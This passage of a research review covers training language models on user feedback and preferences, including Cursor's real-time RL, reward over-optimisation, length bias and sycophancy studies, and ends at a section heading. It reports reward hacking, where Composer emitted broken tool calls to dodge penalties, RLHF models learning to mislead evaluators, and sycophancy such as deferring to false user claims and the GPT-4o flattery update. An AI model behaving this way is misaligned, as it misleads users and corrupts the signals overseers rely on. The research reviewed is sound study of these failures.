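Nie and colleagues trained classifiers to predict five user signals: hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user sent another message within ten minutes. The predictions for thumbs-up and for another message broadly agreed with annotators about which versions were better, but the team decided against using any of the five signals as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

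Users often give a thumbs-up to a finished answer but don't rate the useful question that came before it. For example, if someone asks for a condolence note to a colleague, a good assistant might first ask how well the two know each other, but the user may rate only the finished note. The classifier trained on these ratings then learns to score long answers above useful questions.

Users also tend to react at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. Training on that pattern encourages flattery, the fault that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

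The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs between activities such as romantic role-play and making pictures, so a classifier can predict reactions fairly well by recognising the activity, without judging the response. It can also rely on how happy the user seemed in earlier turns.

GRPO should reduce the effect of the activity and the user's earlier mood on the training signal. All the responses in a group answer the same message in the same conversation, so anything the classifier adds to their scores because of the conversation cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. But a classifier that has learned mostly about conversations may be poor at judging responses. The small differences that remain could be noise or a tendency to score goodbyes highly, and GRPO would magnify them when it divides by the standard deviation.

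The team did use its predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation as extra scores when selecting responses for SFT. This resembles the heart experiment, in which Han and colleagues also trained their policy on the best of several responses. Both projects gave user signals a minor role, and both found that a classifier can be good for evaluating finished models but risky to train them against.

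### A new version every few hours

Cursor updates its models much faster than Meta. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains Composer, a model that edits software at the user's request. Cursor collects billions of tokens from real interactions, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases the new checkpoint if nothing has become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the training data on-policy or nearly so.

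Part of the reward depends on the edits Composer makes. In a live comparison, the updated model's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Tests can check whether some code is correct, but whether a programmer keeps an edit also depends on its style and what she intended.

Cursor's other model, Tab, suggests the next edit while the user types, and it has an even shorter cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simple version. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if she doesn't, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is

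0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when p, the probability that the user accepts it, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance gets 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance gets -0.15, so in the second case the policy gets a higher reward by showing nothing. The developer doesn't have to supply the policy with this probability.

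After training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. For the same amount of work, the total number of accepted suggestions would be almost unchanged (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the gain came from leaving out unwanted suggestions. A writing assistant could use the same reward for suggested sentences, though someone writing an email in a hurry may accept a stiff sentence that they would never have written.

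Fast updates also expose mistakes in the reward quickly. Composer uses tool calls to run commands and read files. At first, Cursor discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to produce broken calls on hard tasks, where it would otherwise have been likely to receive a penalty. Later, it asked more and more clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor fixed the first problem by penalising broken calls and the second by changing the reward.

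Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to catch, because people trying to get work done notice when a model cheats. That holds if the reward captures what those users want. The needless goodbyes from Meta's model are a partial counterexample, because they came from a pattern that real users had rewarded.

### Learning from the next message

Reactions and acceptances carry at most a few bits of information, but users can also explain what was wrong in a follow-up message, such as "less formal, please, we've been friends for years." Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, looked for such messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. An AI classifier labeled 26.5% of users' messages as repeating a request with some correction or added detail, and only 1.25% as expressing praise or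 satisfaction.

Jin and colleagues turn a correction into a comparison:

1. A program finds a follow-up that asks for a change.
2. The model rewrites its earlier response in light of the follow-up.
3. The rewrite becomes the chosen response and the original the rejected one.
4. A reward model checks the pair, and the program discards rewrites that score lower than the original.
5. DPO trains the policy to prefer the rewrite, given only the conversation before the follow-up.

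Step 5 teaches the policy to get the note right the first time. But the user's follow-up may contain information the policy couldn't have known when it wrote the first version. If she mentions the friendship only in her second message, training on the pair encourages the policy to write warmly to a colleague who may be a stranger. Jin and colleagues reduce this problem by giving the policy a short summary of the user's preferences, drawn from her earlier conversations. Among 5,000 users, these summaries showed a clear preference for a serious, formal tone in 84.5% of cases and for a casual, friendly one in 4.9%, so a single default would suit most people and annoy some.

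The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way. An AI judge, OpenAI's o3, compared its responses with ChatGPT's original ones and tried to choose as the user would. The trained model won 54.9% of the time, compared with 32.5% for the starting model. When the training responses were rewritten without showing the model the user's correction, it won 47.3% of the time, so about two thirds of the improvement did not depend on the correction. Filtering mattered even more, since without the reward model's quality check the gain over the starting model was only 2.5 points.

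Ten people also compared 50 responses each and preferred the trained model to the starting model 72.6% of the time. Like the AI judge, they were standing in for the original users.

Another weakness of the training data is that the responses marked as rejected weren't the ones users had complained about. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers kept the users' messages and had Llama write new responses to fit them. A live product wouldn't have this problem, and Jin and colleagues expect larger gains from one that learns continuously, but their experiment used a fixed set of conversations.

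A newer method skips the rewrite. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) takes the response the model has already written and calculates the probability of each token twice, once as usual and once with the user's follow-up added to the prompt. The training signal for a token is

log π(token | prompt, follow-up, earlier tokens) − log π(token | prompt, earlier tokens)

Suppose the stiff note contains the word "passing", which the model gave a probability of 0.20. Given the user's complaint that the note is too formal, the same model gives the word a probability of 0.02. The difference in log probability is log 0.1, or −2.3, so training makes the word less likely. If "father" has a probability of 0.5 both times, its signal is 0 and training doesn't push its probability up or down. The method can therefore identify which words to change, which a heart reaction or a single reward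 score can't do, but it works only as well as the model understands the complaint.

### Who reacts and who stays silent

Most users never give feedback. Xu, Ju and colleagues studied 227,637 public conversations with Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). Of the users, 31% gave feedback, and 19% of conversations contained any. Users liked 2.3% of the chatbot's messages. In an earlier trial, reported in *BlenderBot 3* (2022), users liked 4.0% of the larger model's messages. Both rates are far above Meta AI's 0.1% for hearts, so the rate evidently depends a lot on the product and the kind of reaction.

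Users who react can pull a model away from what most users want. Suppose 10% of users like effusive replies and send a heart to 1% of them, while the other 90% find them tiresome and send none. Effusive replies then get hearts 0.1% of the time. If all users send hearts to 0.05% of plain replies, effusive replies get hearts twice as often, even though 90% of users prefer plain ones. A classifier that counts silence as "no heart" can't distinguish satisfied users who don't react from irritated ones.

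Some users also try to provoke the model. Xu and colleagues classed 26% of the BlenderBot conversations as adversarial because an automatic safety filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages in each. To learn only from the cooperative users, they had crowdworkers check part of the data. A like added only a little information, since at least two of three workers rated 89.7% of the liked messages good, compared with 82.5% of the messages that had no reaction.

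Xu and colleagues learned more from complaints, but the workers often disagreed with those too. They rated as good 38% of the messages that users had labeled off topic and 53% of those labeled nonsensical. Some of these users were careless or malicious, but others may have been right, since only they knew what they had meant. The researchers used both sources to build a reward model, and workers rated 94.4% of the retrained chatbot's responses good, up from 85.3%.

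### Consent and privacy

Users who send a heart at least know they are giving the company feedback, but those who hesitate over a sentence or ask for a shorter note may not know that the company will use this behavior in training as a judgement of the text.

Xu and colleagues' BlenderBot study used conversations from adults in the United States who had agreed to terms that allowed release for research. They also agreed to leave out personal information, and the researchers removed identifying details before anyone annotated, released or trained on the text. Han and colleagues relied on Meta AI's general terms of service and worked with de-identified conversations. An internal review board judged the risk minimal. Nie and colleagues filtered out identifying information before annotation and training.

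Accepting general terms of service is a weak form of consent, since few people read them. Removing names doesn't always make text anonymous. A condolence note that mentions a small firm, a stroke and Thursday's funeral could still identify a family, and the bereaved colleague never agreed to any terms.

Tracking attention is even more intrusive. The reward model in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* takes mouse and eye movements as input, so every round of training requires recording people while they read new responses. Volunteers in a study can agree to this, but a company that did it in a product would be watching how its users read private letters.

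### Does engagement measure quality?

A user who gets a good condolence note copies it and leaves. If the note is stiff, she may send three more messages before giving up. A measure that counts messages would score the second conversation higher.

Different signals can reward opposite behaviour. Users often send hearts at the end of a conversation, so training on hearts halved the number of follow-up questions the model asked. Rewarding the model when the user sends another message would presumably encourage such questions. Neither signal measures what the user needs, which determines whether a good response ends with a question.

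Engagement makes more sense for Meta's chat characters, because people go to them for the conversation itself, and a character that nobody talks to has failed. But people can also regret an evening spent chatting, and a week of activity data won't distinguish that evening from a pleasant one. Neither Meta team reports asking users later whether the time had been well spent. Han and colleagues suggest retention and trust as future targets, but warn that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict from a single response.

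Signals tied to the user's purpose seem more promising. Keeping an edit suggests that it was useful, and a returned purchase or cancelled booking can reveal that a recommendation was bad even though the user praised it at the time. *Learning through Discernment* advises trusting a user's verdict only when she can check the result, and ignoring unclear reactions instead of guessing what they mean. These signals arrive later, however. Jackson and colleagues expect Cursor's feedback to become rarer as its models take on tasks that last for hours, but also clearer, because the user will judge a finished piece of work.

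The sender of the condolence note can check whether it sounds like her, but not whether it will comfort her colleague. If he thanks her for it a week later, he will probably do so in person.

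## What goes wrong when a model is trained to win approval?

Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye too often because users had reacted to goodbyes with hearts, and version 12 of its character model did far better with the reward model than with users. In both cases, training raised a score that was only a proxy for what people wanted. Raising such a score usually improves the text at first, but if training continues for too long, the score keeps rising while the text gets worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

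Training a model to win approval can go wrong if the reward model mispredicts readers' choices, or if it predicts them correctly but the readers approve of something they shouldn't.

### When a higher score means worse text

Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true quality of many responses, and asking people to judge them would be very expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which the researchers used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised a policy against a smaller model's scores and tracked how the gold score changed.

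The gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection, it followed the formula

gold score = d × (a − b × d)

The score starts at 0, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The constant a measures how quickly quality improves at first, and b measures how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back down. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

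If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score has a slope of 1 − 0.5d and peaks at d = 2, where the slope is zero.

| Responses to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

With these invented constants, picking from 16 condolence notes gives 90% of the possible gain. The gain would disappear entirely only at 24 million notes, which is more than any developer would generate. With a worse reward model, the gain would peak at a lower level and after fewer notes.

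Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is much stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the original data.

Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, with its own constants:

gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

If a = 1 and b = 0.5, the score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.72, and the gain is gone at d = 7.39. Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy than best-of-n does for the same improvement, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method is no guide to the other. (The formula also fails very close to d = 0, where it would make the score rise infinitely steeply.)

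Larger reward models could withstand more optimisation. Training them on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than guessing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

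### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall in quality. Suppose the score of a condolence note is its true quality plus independent noise. A note with a very high score probably has both high quality and positive noise. If quality and noise follow normal distributions with equal variance, then on average half of any rise in the score is real improvement, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls.

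Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. The reward model may have learned from ordinary notes that an offer of help is a good sign, but none of those notes contained six offers, so it didn't learn that six are too many.

DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to results from DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. The formula fitted well, but a simple quadratic curve in d fitted about as well. The evidence that quality rises and then falls is therefore stronger than the evidence for the exact shape of the curve.

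### Longer and longer responses

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of comparisons: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and automatically generated preferences between conversational replies (RLCD).

To find out how much of the rise in reward came from length, researchers grouped responses by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared the scores before and after PPO within each group. If the writing had improved, responses of the same length should have scored higher after PPO.

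| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the SFT model, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the SFT model, length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

For the last row, they threw out the reward model and used this formula instead:

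reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

With WebGPT's target of 156 tokens, the length reward is 0.5 for a 78-token response and 1 for a 156-token response. A policy trained only on this reward won about as often as one trained on a learned reward model.

The judges were simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models and may be biased towards long responses, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as ordinary PPO. Picking the longest of eight responses from the SFT model gave longer responses, averaging 141 tokens, but a win rate of only 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty helped by discouraging repetitive padding and so pushing the policy towards more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the length-only win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

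Attempts to control length only partly worked. The researchers tried tripling the KL penalty, deducting reward for length, rescaling rewards, and leaving long responses out of the updates. Some of these runs failed to learn at all, and the rest all produced longer responses than the SFT model. The best result was on WebGPT, where rescaling the reward cut the average response from 230 tokens to 128 and the judges liked the shorter responses about as much. On RLCD, the same change won only 41% of comparisons against ordinary PPO.

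They also balanced the comparisons so that longer responses won as often as they lost. On WebGPT, this removed the reward model's preference for length but cut its accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD, the preference hardly changed. Fein and colleagues had more success balancing their story data in 2025, perhaps because they could choose from over a million pairs, whereas WebGPT has fewer than 20,000.

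Later length controls haven't solved the problem either. They can remove one easy way to raise the score, but the policy can still learn others. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a length correction for DPO changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not reduce over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Responses also grew longer in Lanchantin and colleagues' online training, despite an adjustment for length.

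### When the raters are wrong

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model was right by definition, so they couldn't study mistakes by the judges. They acknowledge this and cite an example of such a mistake from the 2017 work on human feedback, in which a robot hand learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes a similar problem in text. After RLHF on question answering and programming, the models had learned to persuade evaluators even when they were wrong. For comparison, the researchers trained models with a reward given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Those models were right more often, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. Because this reward did not depend on the quality of the explanations, they were unconvincing, and many evaluators marked themselves unsure.

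Sounding right is evidently a different skill from being right, and training a model to win approval rewards it for sounding right. A developer can build a perfect reward for a programming exercise, but approval is the only reward available for the warmth of a condolence note.

### Do people reward agreement?

Sycophancy means sacrificing accuracy or candour to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy.

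One of their tests works even for qualities with no correct answer, because nobody has to decide how good the text is. They asked each assistant to comment on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions, then asked again with a sentence such as "I really like the poem" or "I really dislike the poem" added. The comments became more positive or more negative to match, although the text was the same. A developer could similarly submit the stiff condolence note twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and compare the praise.

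The assistants also deferred to users on facts. When they questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake 98% of the time. Assistants that could correctly identify John Donne as the author of a poem would discuss it as Sylvia Plath's if the user said it was hers.

To see whether human comparisons encourage this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 labelled how the two responses differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model used these labels to predict which response people chose, and was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

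Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors of which response people preferred, but no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful responses. Agreement is only a modest influence among many, but a policy optimised hard enough can still exploit it heavily.

Sharma and colleagues also wrote 266 prompts in which the user states a misconception. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored a persuasive response that agreed with the user above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeable response, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also preferred the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe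 because each agreeable response was the highest-scoring of 4,096 according to a similar reward model.

Optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 responses made the assistant less likely to adopt users' wrong answers or repeat their mistakes. During reinforcement learning, however, the assistant gave more biased feedback and repeated users' mistakes more often. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so preference training can't be the only cause.

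Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain some of the conflicting results. They tested 13 versions of open models, from pretrained models to finished assistants, on multiple-choice questions. If a prompt included someone's claim about the answer, even pretrained models shifted towards that claim, and they shifted further when it came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable source. If the model had already answered and the user merely objected, pretrained models mostly kept their answers. Every model with further training gave way more often than the pretrained model it came from, even on answers it had held firmly.

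Some of the models that changed their answers had only supervised fine-tuning, so preference training can't be the only cause either. These questions all had a right answer. Sycophancy is harder to identify in an opinion about a poem, because an assistant that changes its mind after an objection may have been persuaded.

In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) count five ways researchers measure sycophancy. They also criticize the research for not testing what people perceive as sycophantic, even though sycophancy is about pleasing people.

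### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably increased sycophancy further, because users sometimes favour agreeable responses.

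OpenAI's automated tests looked good before the release. In A/B tests, which give some users the new version and compare their behaviour with other users', people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results than to the expert testers' impressions and released the model.

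By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem. Late that night, it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT‑4o, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to block launches over problems with personality or honesty even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned to let users opt in to an early trial. Its first statement had promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to offer a choice of personalities, on the grounds that one default couldn't suit 500 million weekly users.

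OpenAI wrote this account itself, within days and without figures. It calls its diagnosis an early assessment and hasn't shown that the thumbs signal alone would have caused the problem. The case is still an example of approval misleading a developer twice, first as a reward during training and then as evidence for the release. The A/B tests couldn't correct the thumbs signal because they relied partly on the same ratings.

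### Does a warmer tone cost accuracy?

A user whose father has just died may ask for help answering a relative's condolences, then ask whether a herbal remedy could have saved him. She needs both warmth and the truth. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, April 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, tested whether training a model to be warm makes it less accurate.

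The researchers used SFT, with no raters choosing between responses and no reward, so this is not a direct test of RLHF. They took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to sound warmer while keeping its meaning and accuracy. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten responses, the largest of which was GPT-4o.

The models had become warmer according to a metric based on the old GPT-2, and human ratings confirmed this. The metric measures whether a text is more probable after openings such as "My friend said" than after those such as "The stranger said".

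The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of factual questions:

| Questions | Rise in error rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| General trivia | 4.9 |

The average rise was 7.4 points, but it was 11.9 when the user expressed sadness and 11 when the user stated a false belief. These averages are a better guide to the typical effect than the range of 10 to 30 points in the study's abstract.

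In an example from Oxford Internet Institute (2026), a user thought that Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model answered no and gave the facts of his death. The warm model invited the user to explore an "intriguing piece of history" and claimed that declassified documents supported the idea.

Fine-tuning can damage a model in other ways, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Most of the warm models also did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not simply become less capable. Warm responses were shorter, but the effect was still 7.0 points after controlling for length.

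The rewriting is the weakest part of the design, because the researchers compared a random sample of only 50 rewritten messages with the originals, and GPT-4o may have softened some corrections as it made the tone warmer. If so, the models learned to be vague from the examples. That would still matter to developers, who often produce training data this way. Simply instructing a model to be warmer had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

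Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation, so a model that learns one learns to sacrifice the other. They also suggest that raters in preference training may reward warmth over correctness. The second idea fits Sharma and colleagues' findings, but Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment didn't test it. All four tasks had correct answers, so the results give no reason to prefer a stiff condolence note to a warm one.

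### What helps

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. They warn that this result could depend on their settings, and Singhal and colleagues' length-only policies did better with a penalty than without one. The penalty may help more when the reward is very crude.

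Stopping training early is easy, but the developer can't tell from the reward when to stop. Someone has to check the text with a measure that isn't part of training, as Ye and Benton did with their expert judge.

If a developer splits the same total distance d into k rounds and retrains the reward model on fresh comparisons before each one, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts a gold score higher by b × d × log k. In the earlier example, with d = 2.72, four rounds would raise the score from 1.36 to 3.24. They derived this by assuming that a and b stay constant from round to round, and didn't test it. The formula would also fail for very short rounds.

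Training can use a reward ensemble, which averages the scores that several reward models give each response. If the models' errors are independent, averaging four models cuts the variance of the noise to a quarter. In the earlier example with equal variances, the share of any rise in the score that reflects real improvement would go from 50% to 80%.

But errors that the models share don't average out. Singhal and colleagues' three reward models learned from human judgements, votes and automatic labels, yet the scores of all three correlated strongly with response length (coefficients from 0.55 to 0.72). An ensemble of them would still favour long responses. Using the lowest score instead of the average would protect against one model scoring a response too highly, but not against a bias they all share.

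**Tests and rewards aimed at sycophancy.** Sharma and colleagues made Claude 2's reward model less sycophantic without retraining it, by inserting a user request for truthful answers before each conversation it scored. The responses it picked were consistently less sycophantic than those it picked without the request, though still far from what a perfect judge would have chosen.

A separate test is useful even when the reward can't be fixed, which OpenAI learned after going without one. Yao and colleagues' results suggest that the user in the test should object after the model answers, because a single-message test would miss a model's tendency to back down. Ibrahim and colleagues propose that training for warmth should also reward accuracy, or use examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. There is no evidence yet that either idea works.

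### Sycophancy by topic in 2026

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use. Among a million conversations from March and April 2026, the company found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. It then used an AI classifier to detect signs of sycophancy, such as abandoning a position under pressure or praising an idea more than it deserved.

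It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Relationships were the topic of 12% of the conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude often agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

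Users objected to Claude's view in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% for other topics. When they objected, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations, twice the rate when they didn't. This matches the habit Yao and colleagues traced to later training.

Anthropic then wrote artificial relationship conversations in which the user pushes back. The model in training produced two responses to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's constitution, a form of AI feedback. To test the new models, Anthropic had them continue real conversations in which an earlier Claude had been sycophantic, so they had to change course partway through. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations, and it also improved on other topics.

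Much else had changed between the two models, and Anthropic does not claim that the new training caused the improvement. The classifier was also a Claude model, and the company checked only a small share of its labels by hand.

In one of the conversations, a user wanted praise for their writing and eventually asked the model to estimate their intelligence from it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a very flattering answer. Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model, declined because it had too little information to judge.

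## Does preference training make writing more alike?

Suppose three people each ask a chatbot for a condolence note to the same colleague, whose father has died. All three notes may be excellent, but if they open with the same sentence, the colleague will notice. A win rate can't measure this repetition, because the judge sees only one note from each model in each comparison.

Writing can become more alike in three ways. A model may give nearly the same response every time it gets the same prompt. It may also repeat the same phrases across different prompts, as Anthropic's 2022 assistant did when it told one hostile user after another that they were valued. And models from different companies may write alike, in which case a user who switches chatbots still gets similar writing.

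### Measuring variety

Researchers measure sameness within a prompt by comparing many of a model's responses to it. They measure sameness across prompts by comparing one response to each of many prompts, and sameness between models by comparing different models' responses to the same prompt.

The simplest measure divides the number of distinct words, or runs of words, by the total number. "I'm so sorry about your dad" and "I'm so sorry for your loss" together contain twelve words, eight of them distinct, so they score 0.67. Two copies of either sentence would score 0.5.

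Researchers compare meanings with an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common. Diversity is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of texts.

A third method sorts the responses by idea and calculates an effective number of ideas, e^H, where H = −Σ p log p and p is each idea's share. Three equally common ideas give 3, while shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give 2.8.

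None of these measures takes account of quality. A set of random strings would count as extremely varied.

### RLHF against SFT

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compares the stages of training in two families of pretrained models, LLaMA and OPT. In the main experiment, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with PPO. They sampled 16 summaries per post from each version, for 500 posts.

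The RLHF summaries of a given post were much more alike than the SFT ones, in both wording and meaning. The RLHF summaries were also slightly less varied across different posts. Picking the best of 16 SFT summaries with the same reward model didn't reduce variety across posts, so the reward model can't be the only cause of that loss. A third measure, which counts how often sentences contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference.

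RLHF produced better summaries of both Reddit posts and news articles, according to GPT-4's ratings, though the model had not trained on news articles. Quality fell by about the same amount with and without RLHF when the input changed from Reddit posts to news. RLHF clearly improved how well the model handled new inputs only in a separate experiment on following instructions, and only on the hardest test, where each prompt contained several steps.

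That second experiment showed no meaningful difference in variety. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures, designed for text about a sentence long, work badly on long responses. Their evidence of lost variety therefore comes from short summaries, where a developer might not want much variety.

### The artificial hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested finished chat models on open-ended requests. They sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 requests based on real conversations with ChatGPT. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Randomly paired responses to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

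Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a page about success and wealth.

The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. A plot of responses from 25 models showed two main groups, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

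*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the request with 15 newer models and used an AI model to label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, along with many rarer comparisons. (Some responses offered several.) The paper also labelled responses from 43 of the original study's models, and found a river in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. Both sets of responses had one very popular metaphor and no second cluster of similar size.

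Their more serious objection is that the baseline came from responses to unrelated requests. Two responses to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they will be more alike than responses to unrelated requests, whoever writes them. Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original data, 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That share is two to three times the new baseline, which is a real excess but a far smaller one than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

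Nobody has compared the models with people on these requests. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so a crowd of writers might favour it too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but abandoned it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most submissions. Jiang and colleagues describe the random pairs as only a reference for the scale in a more cautiously worded version of their paper.

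The repetition itself hasn't gone away. Within each of the 15 newer models, the average similarity was 0.805.

### Which stage removes the variety?

Researchers can't tell from finished models alone how much of this similarity comes from preference training. Models from different companies may also resemble each other because they learned from the same web pages or from each other's output, and Jiang and colleagues do not determine the cause.

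*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured the variety of poem continuations from Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model, after each stage of training. The pretrained model scored 45.4%, the SFT version 20.8% and the DPO version 10.8%. SFT removed more than twice as many points as DPO, the preference training stage, although DPO roughly halved the variety that remained. Some of the pretrained model's variety was probably rambling of no value to readers.

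The training data affects how varied a model's writing is, as does the training method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed the Olmo 3 family, in which two lines of models go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in the same order but with different data. The two lines ended up with different amounts of variety in their output.

### Why maximising reward narrows the range

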